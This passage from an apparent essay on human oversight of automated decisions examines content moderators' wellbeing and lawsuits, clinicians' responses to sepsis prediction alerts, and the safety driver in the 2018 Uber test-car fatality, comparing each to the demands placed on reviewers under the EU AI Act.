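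The sample included no current Meta moderators, because the researchers feared that taking part might expose the moderators to scrutiny at work. The very high figure for Meta therefore comes entirely from former moderators. After adjusting for this and other differences, the researchers found no significant difference in distress between platforms.

Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret former moderators' higher distress as a sign of long-term damage. Several interviewees described such damage. One former Meta moderator had become afraid of blood and of crossing town, and he kept away from his partner and small daughter when the memories came. But the survey questioned everyone only once, so the higher distress may instead reflect that the moderators who suffered most were the most likely to leave. Losing the job may also cause some of the distress. Former moderators who had found other work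 scored about four points lower on distress than those who hadn't, and interviewees said that employers outside the industry saw little value in their experience.

### Wellness programmes

Outsourcing companies commonly offer counselling and group activities. At the company that Spence and DeMarco surveyed, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from contact with other people's suffering, but were no less distressed in general. About 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard. Nearly a third worried at least somewhat about confidentiality, and they scored about five points worse on distress.

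The same worry was much more serious among the African moderators. All the interviewees said confidentiality was a main reason they gave up on the sessions, and some described private conversations reaching managers. Tanisha also calculated that two counsellors, each seeing at most 21 people a day, could reach 42 of the more than 200 staff on a shift.

*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, by Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), reports more favourable results. All its authors worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing company, and they followed 311 of its moderators through the company's resilience programme. The moderators practised skills such as calming the nervous system in sessions held during paid time, with attendance of 80–90%. Secondary traumatic stress did not rise significantly. Average burnout rose by about 1.2 points on a scale from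 10 to 50 but stayed in the low range. Resilience and satisfaction from helping others both fell slightly.

These moderators were evidently coping much better than the ones in Nairobi, but the study can't show that the programme was the reason, because it had no control group. TaskUs also screens applicants for their ability to cope with the work and tells them what it involves, whereas several of the African moderators said they had learned what the job was only when training began. Savio and colleagues reasonably argue that withholding support from a control group would be unethical, but that doesn't rule out comparing two programmes, which they suggest for future research.

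Only 131 of the 311 moderators remained in the data at the last measurement, around 14 months into the job. Some had joined too late to reach that point, and others may have ignored the survey or quit. Savio and colleagues don't know how many were in each group. If the moderators who were burning out left, the average among those who stayed would look healthy even if the programme didn't help.

Some remedies alter the content instead, using software to blur images or turn them grey. Savio and colleagues cite experiments in which this reduced negative feelings without slowing the work. Moderators in Africa were less keen. One who had used greyed images said that people missed violations because they couldn't see the picture clearly, and then lost marks for accuracy. There may be a trade-off between protecting reviewers and catching errors, but the mental-health studies can't show whether there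 is one, because none measured whether distressed moderators make more mistakes.

### How long moderators stay

Journalists and former moderators often describe moderation as a job that people soon leave. None of the studies above measured annual turnover, so they offer no figure to compare with the 126% that GAO found among American airport screeners. The available evidence consists of anecdotes and some survey figures on how long moderators had been in the job.

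At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators had been in the role for 21 months on average, and 46% had been there for a year or less. In the earlier online survey, the average was 52 months. Of the African moderators, about half had worked for less than two years in total, and 15% for more than three. We can't calculate a turnover rate from any of these figures, because a company that doubled its staff last year would have many new people even if nobody had left, and a survey of current staff misses everyone who quit after a month.

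The drop from 311 to 131 new recruits at TaskUs is no better as an estimate of turnover. If everyone missing had quit, 58% of the recruits would have left in little over a year, but Savio and colleagues give good reasons to think that many had not quit.

Moderators also lose their jobs without choosing to. One of the African interviewees described colleagues who learned two days before their contracts ended that the company would not renew them. A turnover rate that included such cases would reflect the contractor's business as much as whether people can bear the work. Platforms would have to publish resignations and non-renewals separately to distinguish the two, and the Digital Services Act does not require them to publish either figure.

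### Lawsuits and what they have established

Many moderators have sued, but press reports of their suits don't establish that the claims are true. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators in the United States. The size of the settlement suggests that Facebook took the claim seriously, but the settlement didn't determine whether the company had failed to protect its moderators or whether the work had made them ill. According to Spence and DeMarco, a court in Spain ruled that one moderator's mental illness was due to the work.

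The largest dispute is in Kenya, where Sama provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to Hellerstein's *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023). Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator, says the company dismissed him in 2019 for organising a strike. Meta, which owns Facebook, and Sama have been in court since 2022 over claims of low pay and inadequate mental-health support, according to a report carried by the American broadcaster WHIO. Former workers have also alleged interference with their attempt to form a union and conditions amounting to human trafficking, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*.

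The medical evidence is more substantial. Clinicians assessed 144 former Sama moderators in Kenya and found severe or extremely severe symptoms of PTSD in 81% of them. (The Next Web dates the assessments to 2022, but Abdelkadir and colleagues cite a *Guardian* report of December 2024 on what appears to be the same group.) In Seattle, interviewers diagnosed PTSD in one of 19 moderators. The Kenyan group had worked under far worse conditions, but its members were also in a legal dispute with their former employer, and those with the worst symptoms had the most reason to join. The 81% figure is therefore good evidence that many people in that office became seriously ill, but it isn't an estimate of how common PTSD is among moderators.

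A Kenyan employment court has ruled in favour of 187 former Facebook moderators, according to a headline in Distill Intelligence's *Latest Sama News & Updates*. The headline is undated, and the ruling may have been on a preliminary question, such as an interim order, rather than on whether the companies must pay damages.

In 2026, 30 former moderators brought a new lawsuit for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each. One of them, under the code name MAE, accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who didn't comply, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. In November 2026 more than 100 former workers were still seeking redress for what they call exploitative conditions, Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

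In April 2026 Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). They worked on data annotation, which means labelling images and video to train AI, and not on Facebook moderation, which Sama had left in 2023 and publicly said it regretted taking on. The Next Web connects the contract with footage from Meta's smart glasses. Sama had also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, to help make ChatGPT safer. That work exposed people to material similar to what moderators see, but they were producing training data rather than deciding what stayed on a platform.

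On 9 November 2026 TIME reported, based on a letter to creditors, that Sama was winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Sama attributes the closure to the lawsuits, but the loss of a major Meta contract seven months earlier could have been enough by itself, and a company in liquidation has some reason to blame the people suing it. Even if the moderators win, there may be little money left to collect from Sama, so it matters more to them whether Meta is also liable.

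### Which of these harms could reach a loan reviewer

Moderators describe unwanted mental images, fear of strangers, trouble with intimacy and constant worry about their children. These problems follow fairly directly from what they have watched. A loan application can be sad, for instance if the applicant has lost a job or a spouse, but it is hardly comparable and will not give a reviewer flashbacks.

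The other complaints in the African interviews could arise in any review job. Managers counted output and screen time. The contractor allowed few breaks and could end moderators' employment at short notice. Many had moved to another country for the job and were living there on expired work permits, so they feared the police and could not visit home. Their pay was too low to cover private therapy. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a paper on the mental health of people who test AI systems, cites earlier research on a contract moderator in a richer country who had the same problem and had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see a psychiatrist.

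Moderators signed agreements that forbade them to discuss their work, so they couldn't explain to their families what was wrong. This secrecy made the harm harder to bear, and the survey by Gauthier and colleagues offers some support for that. International moderators who had told fewer people about their job had worse depression and, if they had a qualifying trauma, worse PTSD. The direction of cause is uncertain, because moderators who are unwell may talk to fewer people. Petra also has to keep applicants' details confidential, but she can talk about her workload at home.

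It is hard to tell how much of the moderators' distress comes from these conditions, because the same people also viewed the disturbing content. A comparison group in Seattle, where pay was good and nearly everyone worked in a team, helps a little. Its members did repetitive screen work without disturbing material. None had a mood disorder when interviewed, but eight of the 26 scored above the cut-off for depression on the questionnaire. The pandemic or the strain of customer service could explain those scores as easily as the dullness of labelling data.

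The other comparison comes from Spence and DeMarco, whose sample included 89 people who had moved into moderation from customer support at the same company. Half of them said their wellbeing had improved. They had gone from answering players' questions to work that, for some, included child abuse material, and the company had designed a wellbeing service for moderators. People don't remember very reliably how they felt in an old job, and those who regretted the move may have left. But if the answers are even roughly right, a job that involves disturbing content isn't always worse than the one it replaced.

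A permanent employee of a European bank would escape most of what the moderators in Nairobi went through, but mainly because of her contract and employment law. The rules on human oversight add very little protection. Her bank could hand the 200 daily refusals to an outside company that hires reviewers for six months at a time, ranks them by files closed and forbids them to talk about the work. Article 26 of the AI Act would still require the reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't specify whether a six-month contract or a quota is compatible with those requirements.

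## Clinicians answering sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports that about 1.7 million Americans develop it each year and up to 270,000 die. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, but the first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, also occur in many other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run software that monitors patients' records and warns staff when sepsis seems likely.

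The doctors and nurses who answer these warnings are reviewers, but unlike Petra, they do this on top of their other work and can go and look at the patient.

### From a score to an alert

Epic Systems, whose electronic health records many American hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to the company's figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

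The second model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 doesn't mean a 30% chance of sepsis. The hospital chooses a threshold, and when a patient's score rises above it, an alert appears in the record. A clinician then has to decide whether the patient might really have sepsis, and may examine the patient, order blood tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert. A patient who stays a full day gets 96 scores, so there are many chances for a false alarm.

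Clinicians review only the alerts. If a patient is developing sepsis but the score stays low, no alert appears and the staff have to notice the sepsis themselves. A hospital can catch more of these cases by lowering the alert threshold, but its staff will then get more false alerts.

### What the law expects of the clinician

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The clinician's judgment thus replaces some of the checks that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would otherwise make before the software reached a hospital.

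Sepsis alerts fit this exemption badly because urgent decisions leave little time for review. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said it still considers software a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts staff. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 and became more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation. Such guidance states the agency's view and isn't binding.

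In the EU, sepsis software will often count as a medical device, and the AI Act's oversight duties for AI in such devices start in August 2028. Neither Article 14 of that Act nor the American exemption limits how many alerts a clinician gets in a shift.

### How often the alerts are right

Wong and colleagues followed Epic's second model at four US health systems, starting when each system switched it on. Their data cover 227,091 hospital and emergency visits, 3.3% of which involved sepsis.

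They first measured how well the model distinguishes patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it was higher than the first version's at every site.

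For the other measures, Wong and colleagues set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value, per visit | Alerts per true case, next 4 hours | Alerts per true case, next 12 hours | Alerts per true case, whole stay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 69 | 35 | 8 |
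| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 60 | 26 | 4 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 24 | 22 | 7 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 43 | 21 | 4 |

Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was low everywhere. Out of 1,000 visits at Michigan, about 41 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them and roughly 160 patients who didn't. At MetroHealth, it flagged about 11 of the 18 patients who developed sepsis and 40 who didn't.

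One reason is that sepsis is rare, like the mistakes in Petra's files. But rarity can't explain why Michigan did worst, since sepsis was more than twice as common there as at MetroHealth. Michigan's data came from a specialist centre, and Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs worse where patients are more complex. Presumably many of these patients have alarming records whether or not they have sepsis.

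The 60% figure also excludes patients who became septic before the model could produce reliable scores, which it can't do in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases.

For the last three columns of the table, the researchers instead counted every score above the threshold as an alert and checked whether sepsis followed within 4 hours, within 12 hours or at any time during the stay. On the 4-hour measure, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one true case. Many of those alerts can come from the same patient, since a score that stays high for three hours produces about a dozen.

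### Counting patients or counting alerts

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting, by patient and by prediction, on the same 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. Any score of 25 or more counted as an alert, but the model ran silently, so no clinician saw the alerts.

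The usual method counts patients. The researchers took the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. By this count, there were 6 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC was a good 0.86.

They then counted predictions. For every hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. With this method, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC fell to 0.62.

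Suppose a patient sets off alerts on Monday and Tuesday, and a doctor examines him each time and finds no sepsis. On Thursday his score rises again, and he does develop sepsis. Statistics that count patients rather than alerts record him as a success for the model and omit the two false alarms. But the doctor had to answer those too, and they will influence how she reacts on Thursday.

The difference in length of stay also makes the model look better than it is. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for those with sepsis, so they had less time to set off a false alert.

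A hospital compiling a watch list can reasonably count patients, because it needs to know who is likely to get sepsis at some point. Counting predictions is more realistic for the clinician who answers the alerts, because she has to decide each time whether to leave another patient and come now. But that count probably overstates her work, since several alerts in a row about one patient take less effort than the same number about different patients, and hospitals often mute repeats.

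When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. They think early false alerts blocked later ones that would have been useful. For example, an alert might go off at 2 p.m. while the patient seems fine. His score rises again at 7 p.m., but the system stays silent until 10 p.m., and sepsis begins at 10:30. The first alert came too early to count as correct, and the staff never saw the 7 p.m. alert, which would have given them over three hours' warning.

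I expect a real ward to do somewhat better than this simulation, because a doctor who has seen the first alert may keep a closer eye on the patient. Tufts also used the general version of the model, whereas the four systems in the larger study had each adjusted it to their own patients. Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour silence, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

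### Why clinicians stop responding

Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The usual explanation is alert fatigue.

A correct alert can be useless if the doctor already suspects sepsis. The same commentary reports that the Epic model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to recognise that a doctor already suspected sepsis. Hijjawi and Ssentongo surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital, where an older, rule-based alert popped up whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62.5% said it went off so often that it caused fatigue. Among those who found the hospital's sepsis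 tools unhelpful, about two-thirds complained of alerts for patients already on treatment. Only 14% of the trainees answered the survey, and those who were annoyed may have been more likely to respond.

*Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) traces what happened to each alert in a children's intensive care unit. The bedside nurse had to answer seven questions after each alert. If the answers suggested sepsis, the system called a doctor or nurse practitioner to a short bedside meeting. If the nurse didn't answer within 15 minutes, the system notified the charge nurse, and did so again every 15 minutes.

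| Period | Alerts | Questionnaires completed | Bedside meetings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2019 to January 2020 | 895 | 503 | 40 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 925 | 532 | 12 |

More than half of the alerts were repeats. Others came from routine care. One record showed a heart rate of 531 because a therapist was treating the child's chest with a vibrating vest. The number of alerts per meeting rose from 22 to 77 in a year. Sears and colleagues can't tell whether nurses became quicker to answer "no" or there was less sepsis to find, because the second winter fell during the pandemic and involved far fewer children.

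Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two possible causes of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have time to sort and miss the useful part. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond well to a new alert and then get used to it. Fewer and better alerts should help with overload, while changing an alert's colour or layout might be enough to undo desensitisation.

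In one study, 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York received 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and more than 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies over three and a half years. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

The results mostly favoured overload:

- For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder.
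- For each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient, they were 10% less likely to accept.
- The number of patients or visits a clinician had made no difference.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked responses to six new reminders from their launch. Responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients late in the season had often already been vaccinated. Six reminders is a small sample, and they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

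The link between repeated and ignored reminders may arise partly because a clinician who ignores a reminder is likely to see it again at the patient's next visit.

A third possible explanation is learned distrust. People who hear many false alarms learn that the alarm is unreliable and respond less, even when they have plenty of time. Ancker and colleagues mention this process but include it in their overload hypothesis. They used repeated alerts as a stand-in for uninformative ones because nobody could check more than a million alerts by hand. Their study can't show whether clinicians ignored repeats because they were overwhelmed or because the repeats had seldom been informative.

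If clinicians neglect alerts because they are overloaded, a hospital could hire more people to share the work. But if the cause is distrust, new nurses will learn it from the same false alerts, and only a more accurate model will help. When 24 out of 25 alerts are wrong, giving them little attention is fairly sensible, but it is dangerous for the patient whose alert is correct.

### Alarms and burnout

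Nurses in intensive care units (ICUs) who have more alarm fatigue also report more burnout. In *Correlates of burnout among Chinese ICU nurses*, Wang, Chai and Fan (2026) combined earlier surveys and found a correlation of 0.55 between the two, which is fairly strong on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

The evidence for the combined correlation is thin because only two of the review's 31 studies, with 587 of its 8,219 nurses, measured alarm fatigue. Their results differed widely, and the plausible range for the correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.75. The result also may not apply to sepsis alerts in patient records, because intensive-care alarms come largely from monitors and other bedside equipment.

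It also can't show that alarms cause burnout, because both surveys questioned nurses only once. Burnout could instead cause alarm fatigue, since an exhausted nurse may find the same alarms harder to bear. A third factor, most obviously workload, could also cause both. One of the two surveys measured workload and found a correlation with burnout of 0.74, higher than the combined figure for alarm fatigue. A short-staffed unit with very sick patients would have more alarms and more burnt-out nurses even if the alarms did no harm. To test for a causal effect, a hospital could reduce false alarms on some randomly chosen wards and compare burnout there with the other wards a year later.

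Wang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.48 between burnout and wanting to leave, but none of the alert studies here counted how many clinicians actually quit.

Other research suggests that alerts could add to the strain. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies and mainly positive in 14. In some hospitals, people turned alarms off because nurses had previously been unable to keep up with them.

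But bad alerts don't always tire people. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study also from 2026, reports that some hospital staff said they felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they didn't rely on them. They resemble the loan reviewer who stays well rested by approving everything.

### TREWS and COMPOSER

Clinicians sometimes respond to sepsis alerts. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021; final version published in a journal in 2022) examines how five hospitals used the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a model developed by Johns Hopkins researchers, between April 2018 and March 2020. TREWS screened 469,419 visits and flagged 31,591, including 82% of those that involved sepsis.

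Doctors or other qualified clinicians entered a judgment on 89% of the alerts, and on 73% within three hours, although they weren't required to respond. In earlier studies of similar tools, clinicians had typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. Clinicians in this study confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Septic patients got their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when a clinician dismissed it or hadn't evaluated it by then.

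*Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) reports that in-hospital mortality among septic patients was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. This does not prove that the alert made the difference. Clinicians probably confirm the clearest cases fastest, and those patients might have received prompt treatment anyway.

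A high response rate also doesn't show that the responses were right. Clinicians dismissed 29% of the evaluated alerts for patients who met the researchers' later criteria for sepsis. They were more likely to wrongly dismiss alerts in the evening, at night, and when the patient lacked typical symptoms, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

Clinicians may also have confirmed some false alerts. They confirmed 10,644 alerts, but only 5,388 of those patients met the later criteria for sepsis. The criteria may have missed real cases, but some clinicians may also have trusted the model too much, as doctors sometimes do in experiments with faulty medical AI. Some patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need, though Henry and colleagues say they had no way to measure over-prescription. Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins are entitled to revenue from a company that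 licenses the technology.

COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego, is the other well-known success. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) compared septic patients treated before and after two emergency departments started using it, 6,217 in total. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received the full recommended treatment rose by 5 points. The study ran from 2021 to 2023, so changes in the pandemic or other hospital practices could explain part of the improvement.

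*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a review that combined 18 studies, also found a risk of death about 19% lower where emergency departments used alerts. Another review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of septic patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under normal care. Alerts can evidently help patients even when many of them are false.

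### What differed

More accurate alerts may not be the main reason clinicians accepted TREWS. It flagged 31,591 visits, of which 8,033 involved sepsis by the researchers' criteria, so its positive predictive value was about 25%. Clinicians kept answering its alerts even though about three in four were wrong. Epic's second model had nearly the same positive predictive value at two of the four health systems. The comparison is rough, because the studies defined sepsis differently and TREWS detected 82% of cases, while Epic's model detected 60%. Epic's model would produce more false alerts if it were set to detect 82%.

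Clinicians had very few alerts to answer. The 1,965 who used TREWS evaluated 28,243 flagged visits over periods of 11 to 24 months, depending on the hospital. That is about 14 visits each, or roughly one a month, though emergency staff probably had more. Even so, clinicians were less likely to respond when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which fits the overload explanation.

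The alerts were also easy to check. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. After early feedback from staff, the developers had set the model to alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, which a clinician could verify at the bedside. Earlier alerts might have saved more time, but clinicians would have found them harder to believe.

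The American exemption depends on a clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation, but none of the interviewees fully understood how the model worked, and some wrongly thought it checked fixed limits, as the previous system had. They had little time to look at which factors had raised a patient's score. They trusted the model because of its record and their colleagues' opinions. They checked its conclusion by examining the patient, which is a real review but not a review of the model's reasoning. Petra can't do the same because she doesn't see her loan applicants in person.

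TREWS interrupted people less than the systems in Pennsylvania and the children's unit. It showed an icon in the patient list instead of a pop-up, and it let clinicians carry on without responding. The developers also trained staff before the launch, tried the system on a small group and monitored its use through weekly emails. Clinicians who had recently dealt with an alert were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one in time, which is the opposite of desensitisation. (Those who liked the system may simply have kept using it.)

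Nobody has tested these features separately, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The commentary that reported the 13% figure emphasises that clinicians helped design TREWS, but it also lists differences in training data, setting and institutional support. I suspect the low number of alerts mattered a lot, because the other features would be hard to sustain without it. A clinician can go to a bedside to check a probably false warning once a month, but not 20 times a shift.

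Hospitals could lose this advantage by adding more models. One alert a month per clinician is easy to handle, but adding similar software for kidney failure, falls, strokes and a dozen other conditions would multiply the load even if no model got worse. Some hospitals assign dedicated staff to screen alerts before they reach the ward. Henry and colleagues think this would be hard to extend to many conditions. It would also create a job much closer to Petra's, in which someone reviews warnings all day about people she never meets.

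## The safety driver charged after the 2018 Uber test-car death

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a self-driving test car and takes over when it goes wrong. The driver may have two seconds to react, while a doctor who gets a sepsis alert usually has time to walk to the bedside. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber.

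The fullest account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates the causes of accidents but doesn't assign legal fault.

### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system. Its sensors first picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead.

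| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | System's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
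| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | System sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

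The system did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only very hard braking could have prevented it. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, though the car could manage about 9. If avoiding a crash required more than the limit, the software delayed braking for one second, without alerting the driver, so that the system could check that the hazard was real and the driver could take over. After that second, the system braked up to its limit only if doing so would avoid the crash entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Vasquez's alert came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

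Uber restricted the car's automatic braking because false alarms would have made it brake violently for no reason. It relied on the driver to catch what the system missed. Hospitals face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed cases when they set the threshold for sepsis alerts.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got broadly similar results with a real car and a crash dummy.

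### What Vasquez was doing

A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's face. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34% of the time, nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash but one lap earlier. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

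A television show was streaming on Vasquez's account from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash at 9:58. She and her lawyers gave different explanations of what she was looking at instead of the road. Vasquez told the NTSB that she was using the tablet on which drivers logged events, but its data show no such activity. Her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the show played on another phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023).

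The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A consultant objects on their website, Visual Expert, that the NTSB emphasised how poorly people supervise self-driving cars and then blamed the driver anyway. That is a fair reason to doubt the estimate, since someone supervising a car may react more slowly than someone driving it. The objection is a weaker defence of Vasquez, because she didn't give herself the chance to react.

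The driver had covered the route in self-driving mode more than 70 times and may well have learned that the car could handle it. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Fatigue doesn't explain her inattention, according to the NTSB. The vigilance decrement doesn't explain it either, at least within that trip, because the show was already playing when she reached the public road.

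### How Uber organised the job

Uber's safety drivers in Tempe earned about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits, well above what many had earned before, according to Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022). Vasquez says one of her earlier jobs was moderating Facebook posts. Many of her colleagues were proud of the work, so low pay and low status don't explain why some of them stopped watching the road.

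The work was monotonous. Two former drivers told CityLab (2018) that drivers repeated the same loops for eight to ten hours with one scheduled half-hour break, and one said that an hour or two could pass without having to take over from the car. Uber said drivers could rest whenever they needed to. Both men had lost their jobs over safety violations, which gave them a reason to criticise Uber, but they also put much of the blame on Vasquez.

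A year earlier, drivers had intervened far more often. During one week in March 2017, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on a loop in Tempe. Drivers told Wired that it was easier to concentrate then. Better software made the job harder, as the low-prevalence effect would predict.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. Ideally, the driver would call out cyclists and stop signs, and a colleague would check on a laptop whether the system had detected them. Uber then introduced the tablet and removed the colleague, which allowed it to run more cars. It said the second person had only taken notes and had never been responsible for safety.

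The NTSB disagreed that nothing was lost, and the drivers' accounts support its view. Calling out hazards kept the driver looking at the road, and few people would watch television beside a colleague. Two drivers Uber fired for taking photos told Wired that they wouldn't have done it with someone else in the car. One had done it on his first day alone. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments on rare targets, a second searcher didn't help, but those searchers were already looking at the screen.

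Uber seldom checked the recordings from the cameras inside its cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the others. With so few checks, nobody can tell how common phone use was. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The award was based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which managers could judge without knowing where she was looking.

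Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers to urge them to put a second person back in each car. He also argued that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely.

After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and limited each person to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. It also installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The AI Act does not set a numerical limit like the four-hour one.

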